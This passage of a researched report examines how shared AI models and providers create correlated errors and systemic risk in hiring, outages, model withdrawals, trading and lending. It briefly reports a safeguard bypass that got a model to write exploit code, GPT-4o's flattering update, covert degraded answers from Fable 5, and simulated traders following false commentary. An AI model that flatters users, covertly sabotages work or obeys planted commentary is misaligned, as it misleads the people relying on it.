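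In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, but on different questions. Surprising outcomes raise the correlation because they make almost every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

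A low effective number can reflect shared correct answers as well as shared errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models decide which software packages were relevant to cryptography and calculated, from all their answers, right and wrong, that they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. By the same calculation, five perfect models would count as one because their answers would be identical, even though they would never fail together.

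### Shared errors in hiring

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlated judgements could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate a market in which every firm offers the same kind of job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When the firms used different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

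The comparison with random choice exaggerates the harm, since even perfect models would all reject people who are unsuited to the job. The simulation also lets the same person interview at every firm. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which each firm hires one person and each person takes one job. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory of algorithmic monoculture predicts. Their chance of hiring the applicants whom the researchers themselves had rated highest was lowest in that case.

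Firms did best when they used the latest models from different providers. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work did better when all the firms used the same model, because they tended to have several offers and could choose their favourite. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's view that counting rejections is a poor way to judge a market with a fixed number of jobs.

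### From test questions to working systems

Models in a test usually get the same short instructions, while a bank or hospital writes its own. Changing the wording alone seems to make little difference. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent models across three versions of the instructions and two settings for how much their answers vary. In the study of rough estimates, differences between runs, some of which used different prompts, accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors.

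Firms also give a model their own records, rules, tools and examples, which could change its errors much more. Tieman and Markou argue that a fair comparison should cover the whole configuration, including memory and earlier interactions, but they tested the models without such additions. These studies do not show how similar two banks' finished products would be if both ran on current language models. The Stanford study of commercial products came closer to answering that question, but it tested an older generation of technology.

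Multiple-choice tests may also understate how often models err. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were the right ones. More frequent errors give firms more chances to be wrong together, but written answers can also be wrong in more ways than a choice of four options allows.

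Models disagree a lot on some business tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used several models to turn call transcripts into numerical measures, and the results depended substantially on the model. This was still true of new versions released by September 2026, although they agreed more on a measure that required counting because they had become better at it. Two firms that use different models for such work may reach different conclusions, which protects them from making the same mistake but means that at least one of them is wrong.

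Human reviewers can reduce joint errors more than individual ones. Suppose two banks' models make the same mistake on a loan application, and a reviewer at each bank independently catches 80% of such mistakes. Each bank misses 20% of them, but both miss the same one only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). This protects any one applicant well, but if the mistake affects a thousand similar applicants, each bank still gets about 200 of them wrong. The protection is also weaker if both reviewers are persuaded by the same plausible explanation from the model.

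Shared errors make a second model a less independent reviewer of the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). Kim and colleagues found the same problem on HELM, where judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

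The correlations in these tests also cannot be used directly as ρ in the ten-firm example, because they measure whether models miss the same questions, while the example is about whether firms fail in the same year. If two models both misread a rare clause that appears in a few contracts every week, the two firms that use them will make errors at a steady, low rate, and no year will be especially bad. But if a new tax rule puts that clause into every contract from 1 January, both firms will start making the mistake on the same day.

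## When a shared AI service stops or changes for all its customers

A new tax rule can make two firms start making errors on the same day. An AI provider can do the same to thousands of firms if its service goes down, or if it withdraws a model or changes how a model behaves.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude (made by Anthropic) and Grok (made by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company) all failed for some users on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agents can run on other companies' models, had trouble during the same hours.

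| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | about 10 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Cursor | 7:17 a.m. | 9:31 a.m. | Errors from Anthropic's models |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Most of these details come from the companies' statements and status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The routing error kept some people from reaching ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex until OpenAI fixed it at about 8:17. OpenAI's status page also listed another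 period of errors, which the company said it had ended with "mitigation" measures. It warned that some people might have to pair their phones with Codex again afterwards.

Cursor's problems came from its supplier, Anthropic. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026), a copy of Cursor's status notice, lists errors in five Claude models over 2 hours and 14 minutes. The errors affected Cursor's editor and the agents it runs for customers in the cloud. Cursor posted its first notice almost an hour after Anthropic's problems began, so some programmers may have spent that time looking for a fault in their own work.

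Customers with two providers were not necessarily better off. Duke University offers both Claude and OpenAI's services, and a notice from its IT office, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), reported problems with both. Switching models does little good when several services fail at once, as Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Google's Gemini might have been a usable backup. Some people reported problems with it too, but Google had not confirmed an outage, according to Walker (2026) in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

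### Whether the outages had a common cause

On 4 September Xinhua reported that public information had not confirmed a common cause. The best evidence for one concerns Claude and Grok, which began having trouble within about ten minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that use its computers, but did not name them. Anthropic could well be one of them. According to ITPro, it agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis.

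However, Anthropic had not said whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis. It also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and SpaceXAI has more than one site in Memphis and did not say which had failed. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) says that Claude's users received "overloaded" messages, which would fit a sudden loss of computers. This is weak evidence, because a surge in demand would produce the same messages and an AI system wrote the summary. If one fault in Memphis caused both outages, a company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup would have lost both.

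OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the others. It began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different cause. The large cloud companies reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

The overlap could be a coincidence. If OpenAI has a three-hour incident every ten days on average, a three-hour outage at another provider would overlap with one about 2.5% of the time. If the other providers had 40 such outages a year between them, about one a year would coincide with an OpenAI incident by chance. So if Claude and Grok failed because of Memphis, it would not be extraordinary for OpenAI to have unrelated trouble on the same morning.

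Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot judge how likely such an event is to recur if nobody has established what caused it. A company that uses both Claude and ChatGPT needs to know whether the event was a coincidence or whether both providers depend on something they share.

### How failover works

A company that wants automatic failover usually puts a small program, called a router, between its own software and the models. The router sends each request to the usual provider. If it gets an error, or no answer within a set time, it tries again after a short pause. Once too many requests have failed, say half of those in the past minute, it stops using that provider and sends everything to the backup. It then sends the usual provider occasional test requests, and when these succeed, it gradually moves the work back.

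To prepare for this, the company needs an account with the backup provider, a high enough request limit, and instructions tested on the backup model. Agents also need a record of what they have already done. If an agent paid an invoice just before the fault and the payment wasn't recorded, the backup agent may pay the invoice again.

In *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), GitHub reports that a fault at a provider caused errors in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for four and a half hours on 16 July 2026. An average of 1.4% of requests failed, peaking at 30.85%. Other models were largely unaffected, so users of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, could easily avoid the errors by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose one.

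Error rates like these affect agents more than people asking single questions. An agent that needs ten successful requests to finish a job, and does not retry, finishes 87% of jobs when 1.4% of requests fail, but only 2.5% of jobs when 30.85% fail.

### How failover can overload the next provider

Failover can also spread an outage from one provider to others in a cascade. Suppose providers A, B and C each serve 60 requests a second and can handle 80. If A fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, B and C each receive 90 requests a second and cannot serve 10 of them. If customers resend every failed request a second later, the load on each provider rises to 100, then 110, and reaches about 680 after a minute. Most requests then fail, including those from customers who have always used B or C.

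If only half of A's customers had a backup, B and C would receive 75 requests a second each and could handle the load. In this example, B and C become overloaded when more than two-thirds of A's customers can switch, so failover becomes less dependable as more companies adopt it. The threshold also depends on the size of the provider that fails. If A normally served 120 requests a second, a third of its customers switching would use up all the spare capacity at B and C.

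Real routers usually wait longer after each failed attempt, which slows the growth in demand. A provider can also protect its existing customers by refusing requests above a fixed limit. The newcomers' backup then fails unless they have paid to reserve capacity.

There is no evidence that this kind of overload happened on 3 September. According to ITPro, some people on the social network X suggested that users of Grok and Claude had moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. ChatGPT did fail last, which fits that explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. OpenAI's traffic figures for the hour before the error would help settle the question. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that activity rose at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during an earlier OpenAI outage. That makes the first step of the cascade, in which users move to other services, plausible, but the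 article doesn't report that any of those services failed as a result.

A better-documented danger is that a service fails again while it is recovering. In a post-mortem, OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 23 July that began when network maintenance went wrong at one of its suppliers. ChatGPT and the interface used by other companies' software recovered after three and a half hours. The supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then disrupted them again, and full recovery took another three hours. A rush of returning users can look like malicious traffic, though it may not have triggered the defences here. Few of OpenAI's customers could have known that they depended on this supplier's maintenance work, let alone on its defences.

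OpenAI's own changes can also affect several products at once. In another post-mortem, OpenAI describes a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so requests failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses. Undoing the update restored the service, but a separate bug in the system that distributes updates led to a second period of errors.

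### When a provider withdraws a model

Engineers can usually repair an outage within hours, but a withdrawal can last for weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it down on 12 June in response to an order. The order also affected Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone who shared the service, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use the models. The law firm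 Steptoe called this feature of the case stranger than the withdrawal itself.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic has an interest in making the flaw look minor, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the technique.

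Many customers went back to an older model. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from all versions of Copilot on 12 June and told users that other Claude models still worked. A health research group at Ashoka University in India had planned to test Fable 5 on medical questions, but its leader, Suvrankar Datta, told Mint that the group was returning to Claude Opus 4.8 (*Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*). Cosmic, which sells content-management software, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved every customer's agents to Opus 4.8 automatically, with no downtime. This is Cosmic's own account, and staying online does not mean that the agents worked as well on the older model.

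The disruption would probably have been worse if customers had used Fable 5 for a year instead of three days. They also had a convenient substitute in Opus 4.8, because the order named only two models. Opus 4.8 would have been a much less useful backup on 3 September, when it was among the models that failed at Cursor. An older model from the same provider can therefore replace a withdrawn one, but an outage may affect both the older and newer models.

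Some founders worried about competition as well as continuity. Aryan Grover, whose Indian company builds agents for lawyers, told Mint that he expected Fable 5 to return only for Americans, which would put his team at a disadvantage. Anthropic instead restored it worldwide. But a firm in an adoption race has good reason to fear losing a model that its rivals keep.

A company can reduce this risk by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the suspension could increase the use of such models, including Chinese ones. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were talking about open models, though talking about a switch is much easier than making one. The most capable open models were all Chinese, and the US government might restrict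 those too, so a company that switched to avoid one government order could face another.

Providers also withdraw models for commercial reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, after Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says that the decision removes OpenAI's models from the selection Cursor manages, but that programmers can still use supported models through their own OpenAI accounts. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date in November, which gave customers more than two months to prepare, whereas Fable 5's users had no notice.

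### When a model changes but keeps answering

Status pages mainly record whether a service responds, so they can show normal operation even when a change has made the service's answers worse in thousands of products.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later and published a post-mortem in May. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

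The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and most people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so complaints spread within days. A similar change in a model that summarises patient records might go unnoticed for much longer.

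Software companies can often protect themselves against updates by asking the provider for a fixed, dated version of a model. This does not protect them from faults in the systems that run the model. According to a post-mortem that Anthropic published in September 2025, three overlapping bugs in the systems running Claude made its answers worse during August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

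Anthropic took weeks to work out what was wrong. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different computers, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that had gone badly.

Each customer has even less evidence than the provider. Suppose a bank's software misreads 2% of documents and a hidden change raises this to 4%. If the bank checks 100 documents a week, it expects two errors before the change and four after. But even without a change, it would find four or more errors in about one week in seven. If it checked 5,000 documents, it would expect 100 errors before and 200 after, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Ten banks that each checked 500 documents and shared their results would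 have the same evidence.

Providers sometimes deliberately change a model's answers without telling users. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to requests that Anthropic suspected were part of an effort to train a competing model, and users were not told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". According to todai (2026), a news digest that cites *The Verge*, Anthropic apologised and said it would instead send such requests to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice. A customer whose harmless work resembled the suspicious requests would have had no obvious way to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary mistake.

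Anthropic announced the change it made when Fable 5 returned in July, warning that the new filter would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and that users would see a notice when their request went to Opus 4.8 instead. An announced change can still lower the quality of many products on the same day, but customers at least know what to check.

### The scale a shared software fault has reached

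The faulty security update of 19 July 2024 had much larger consequences than any of these AI incidents, although no AI was at fault. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file telling its Falcon program which suspicious behaviour to look for. The file required the program to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because of a bug.

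CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, the 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Many customers had set Falcon to install new versions late, so that others would find any faults first. This did not protect them, because the setting applied to the program but not to the files it used. Asking for a fixed version of an AI model has a similar limitation. A contractor or component shared by several firms can also expose all of them to a single security failure.

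Repairs took much longer than on 3 September 2026. A provider can restore an AI service for every customer from its own data centres, but many of the crashed computers could not download a correction. Technicians often had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the program's Windows installations were running again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American competitors recovered sooner. Even after Delta had restarted many of its computers, the system that assigned crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog.

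## Trading and lending systems that react alike

Trading and lending systems can cause harm together even when each one works as its designers intended, because each changes the prices or the supply of credit that the others respond to.

### How similar orders move a price

In the earlier example, fifty funds with similar models hold the same bond. Say the bond trades at 100 and each fund's order moves the price by 0.1. If the funds judged a piece of news independently, about half would buy and half would sell, and a typical imbalance of seven orders would move the price by 0.7. If every model recommends selling, the fifty sell orders lower the price by 5, to 95.

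The lower price can trigger more sell orders. Many investors leave a standing instruction, called a stop-loss, to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If twenty investors have all chosen 95, they all sell when the price reaches 95, and it falls to 93. If they have chosen twenty different levels (95, 94, 93 and so on), only the first sells, and the price stops at 94.9.

Borrowing can have the same effect. Suppose a fund uses 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money to hold bonds worth 100, and its lenders let it hold bonds worth up to five times its own money. When the price falls by 5%, the bonds are worth 95 and the fund's own money shrinks to 15. It can now hold only 75 in bonds, so it has to sell 20, about a fifth of its holding. Those sales lower the price for everyone else who has borrowed to buy the bond, whether or not they use AI.

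If each fall of 1 in a bond's price triggers sales that lower it by another 0.5, an initial fall of 5 grows to 10 (5 / (1 − 0.5)). If the further fall is 0.8, the total is 25. If it is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until someone decides the bond is cheap and buys it. Such buyers have to disagree with the sellers, so they are harder to find if most investors use similar models.

The first sales in this example have a common cause, the models' shared reaction to the news. The later sales are a cascade that spreads through the price, even between funds that have never dealt with one another.

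### August 2007 and May 2010

Funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily between 7 and 9 August 2007, although the American stock market as a whole rose that week. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. They had built their models separately, but from much the same published research and price records, and many had borrowed to hold similar shares.

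Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, did not have the funds' trading records, so they calculated the returns of a simple strategy of the same general kind, which bought shares that had just fallen and bet against those that had just risen. It would have lost nearly 7% over the three days and regained almost 6% on 10 August. The quick recovery points to forced selling, since bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. This lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds, which then had to sell as well.

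The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened within minutes. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that afternoon, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The exchange's safeguards then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

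*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites this crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as a case of similar algorithms acting in step. That description fits the high-frequency traders, but the regulators traced the start of the crash to a single seller.

In both cases, computers followed rules that people had set in advance. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such programs from AI agents, which can change their strategy as conditions change. An agent might stop selling when a price has fallen too far, or it might make the same mistake as every other agent.

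### Seven language models as traders

Ross, Lo and colleagues tested whether language models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, how much the price had fluctuated, and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

They then removed the part of each answer that the gap between price and value could explain. For example, a model might buy 1.2 units for each point by which the asset is underpriced. If it buys 30 units when the asset is underpriced by 20 points, the gap explains 24 of them, and something else, such as optimistic analysts, explains the other 6. The researchers measured how closely these remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. A shared remainder pushes all the models' orders in the same direction, though it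 is not necessarily a mistake, since it can be sensible to listen to analysts.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes between models' answers (p ≤ 0.001 for both). Having the same provider made no significant difference. If many such models traded together, the variance of their average remainder could not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, even a large group of them would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent traders would.

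Seven models are too few to settle the question. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions, did find that models from the same provider shared more errors.

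Random variation could also explain part of the link with capability. If weaker models' answers vary more between runs, averaging five answers still leaves more noise, which would lower the correlation between weaker models even if they had the same underlying tendencies. But the direction of the result agrees with Goel and colleagues' finding that more accurate models made more similar mistakes on test questions.

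### When the shared information is sound

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the rest placed random orders. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order. The researchers ran each combination five times and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

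The tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced traders who ordered at random. This could be expected, because the simulation gave the models an approximate figure for the asset's true value, which real investors have to work out for themselves.

The models differed mainly in how strongly they responded to a mispricing. The table shows results for markets in which every trader was a language model, including a later test with false commentary.

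| Model | Units ordered per point of mispricing | Tracking error with sound information | Orders in the right direction with false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Flash Lite in the first test) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Large orders correct a price faster, but only if the market can absorb them. The simulation's price rule makes it possible to work out the limit. If every trader orders λ units per point of mispricing, and each unit of the average order moves the price by δ, then

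new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

When δ is 0.5, the first Gemini model's orders reduce a gap of 20 to about 5 in one round, and Sonnet's reduce it to 8.5. In a market with few other buyers and sellers, δ might be 1.5. Sonnet's orders would then push the price 14.5 beyond the true value, and the swings would shrink each round. Gemini's would push it 25 beyond, and the swings would grow until the traders ran out of cash or shares. Each order would be reasonable by itself, since every trader buys when the asset is cheap and sells when it is expensive, but together the orders would overshoot because all the traders would be correcting the same gap at once.

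### When the shared information is false

In the next experiment, the language models read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version the commentary was generic and conflicting, and the models still priced the asset better than random traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed figure for the true value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one.

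When the true value rose to 120, a model that relied on the commentary would have estimated it at about 92 to 96, and so would have sold at a price of 100 when it should have bought. Pricing got worse as more language models took part, and in a market made up entirely of them, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the remarks were mixed, but when they were false, even Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did so less than half the time.

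The result may reflect obedience to the commentary more than financial judgement. A model that followed the commentary exactly would have aimed for a price 18 to 28 points too low, depending on the true value at the time. People might also have followed unanimous advice, but the experiment tested no human traders, and it ran each condition only three times. In a real market, investors read different sources, and some would try to profit by betting against a false story.

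A brief version of this happened on 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell by about 1%. Prices recovered within minutes, after the agency denied the report, whereas the models in the experiment never received a denial.

Each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, so the results do not show whether a mixture would have been safer. Ross and colleagues argue that a mixture would help only partly, because different models would still receive the same news. The simulated traders also started with the same cash and shares, unlike real funds, whose starting positions vary more, so they tended to reach their limits at similar times whichever model they used.

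### Investors deciding whether to withdraw

An experiment by economists from two central banks and two universities gave a less uniform picture of language models. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published in the European Central Bank's (ECB's) research bulletin, simulated mutual fund investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. They argue that the same reasoning applies to bank runs, where customers also have to guess what others will do.

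In a simple version of the choice, anyone who withdraws gets 5. Those who stay get 10 if the fund survives and nothing if it fails. If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do, and if the investments are good enough, it survives even if everyone withdraws. In between, the outcome depends on what the investors expect each other to do. If each expects the others to stay, they all stay and get 10. If each expects the others to withdraw, they all withdraw because staying would get them nothing, and their withdrawals make the fund fail.

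Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns, and comes to prefer the one with the highest estimate. The second used language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a stove and then avoids cold stoves as well. Suppose staying pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of 9. A program has estimated this average correctly, but after a default it moves its estimate halfway towards the latest result, from 9 to 4.5. Withdrawing pays a certain 5, so the program withdraws. As long as it keeps withdrawing, it gets no new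 results from staying that could correct this low estimate.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues explain in *Ex Machina*, the longer paper behind the article, that the excessive withdrawals arise when the fund may default. The programs coordinate well, but on an outcome that leaves them all worse off. In other experiments, learning programs have coordinated on high prices, which benefits the programs' owners at customers' expense.

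The language models acting as investors never withdrew when the fund's investments were strong. In the middle range, some withdrew and others stayed, although the models were identical and had the same instructions. The researchers used a language model to analyse each investor's written reasoning and found that the investors had different beliefs about what the others would do. The instructions did not favour any of these beliefs.

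A mixture of decisions is hard to predict, but it can be safer than a single shared decision. For example, suppose a fund can repay 40 of its 100 investors but fails if more withdraw. If each investor independently has a 30% chance of withdrawing, the fund fails only about 1% of the time. If all 100 follow one shared decision with a 30% chance of withdrawing, it fails 30% of the time.

Anand and colleagues then gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of how strong the fund's investments were. The estimates had no effect on the Q-learning investors, but they made the language models' beliefs more similar and led the models to take the same action. An investor with a low estimate has reason to think that others received low estimates too. Giving investors different information can therefore make them act more alike, which would help the fund if they all stay and hurt it if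 they all leave.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In Ross and colleagues' market, the models had a figure for the true value that indicated whether to buy or sell, whereas in the middle range of the withdrawal game, both actions were reasonable. Language models may act alike when the information they receive points to one answer and differ when it does not. The false commentary clearly pointed to one answer and included instructions for trading on it.

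Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removed much of the variation between runs. Anand and colleagues looked at individual decisions, and that variation was their main finding. A model could tend to sell in the same scenarios as its rivals and still give different answers from one run to the next. Fifty funds that each asked it once would then place more varied orders than the panel test suggests.

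Both results could therefore be true of the same models. A bank run often begins with a rumour, and a rumour that every agent reads might provide the shared reason to withdraw that the withdrawal game lacked. Researchers could test this by adding the false commentary to that game.

The Q-learning results may be more relevant to current markets, because Q-learning is a type of reinforcement learning, which Anand and colleagues say trading firms commonly use. But the version they tested is much simpler than a commercial trading system, which has loss limits and people who can switch it off. The program's tendency to withdraw too often also depends on how it learns. If it regularly tried staying again, it could correct its estimate.

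### When lenders react alike

Similar lending models can reduce the supply of credit, much as similar trading models lower a price. Imagine ten banks use software that stops lending to restaurants once more than 5% of them have defaulted. When defaults reach 6%, all ten banks stop. Healthy restaurants that need to renew a loan cannot, and another 3% of restaurants default. The default rate rises to 9%, which appears to confirm that the software was right. If the banks had set different limits, many of those restaurants could have borrowed elsewhere and survived.

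The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that common weaknesses in the models behind firms' main decisions could leave some households or businesses without a service. It adds that firms might have to pay compensation if customers successfully challenged those decisions in court. These are possible outcomes, and neither of the two experiments tested lending.

Banks shared ways of judging borrowers long before they used language models. For decades, most large American lenders have relied on credit scores from one company, FICO. But each bank combines the score with its own records and sets its own limits, so their decisions still vary somewhat. Two banks that handed the whole decision to similar AI systems could lose that variety. However, a reduction in lending takes weeks or months to spread, so bank managers and regulators have more time to notice it than they had in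 the flash crash.

### What the authorities know and what they fear

Financial authorities have good evidence that firms are adopting AI, but when they discuss AI systems moving markets by reacting alike, they are mostly warning about the future.

In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) published a report by its scientific advisers on AI and systemic risk. The advisers warned that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. In SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the advisers say they examined how the properties of AI could interact with known sources of financial instability. Because finance tends to adopt new technology intensively, they did this while AI's effects on the economy were still uncertain.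 Their warning therefore rests on reasoning about mechanisms such as the one in the bond example.

EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes an ECB paper of 18 November 2026 that draws on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. The paper finds that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. It warns that the same technology could expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank could also lose money if AI damages the businesses of companies it has lent to, even if the bank's own systems work perfectly. The paper cautions that the surveys use different definitions and cannot be compared directly, and it calls for better data.

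In August 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's also warned that AI could make it easier for customers to compare accounts and move their savings to a bank that pays more, according to Eastern Eye. If software did this automatically, a bank could lose deposits much faster than before. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Moody's regards customers' trust in their bank as an important protection, but an agent told only to find the highest interest rate would probably not take that trust into account.

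The Bank of England's warnings became more specific during 2026. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry on AI in financial services, it said that its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, expected the risks to increase, possibly quickly, as firms deployed more advanced AI. On 12 November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of traders to buy and sell at any moment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, and concluded that more autonomous systems could amplify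 volatility and the pressure on firms that need cash quickly.

The Bank of England is gathering its own evidence by running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that the aim is to find out which design features could make agents herd.

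### How much AI decides alone

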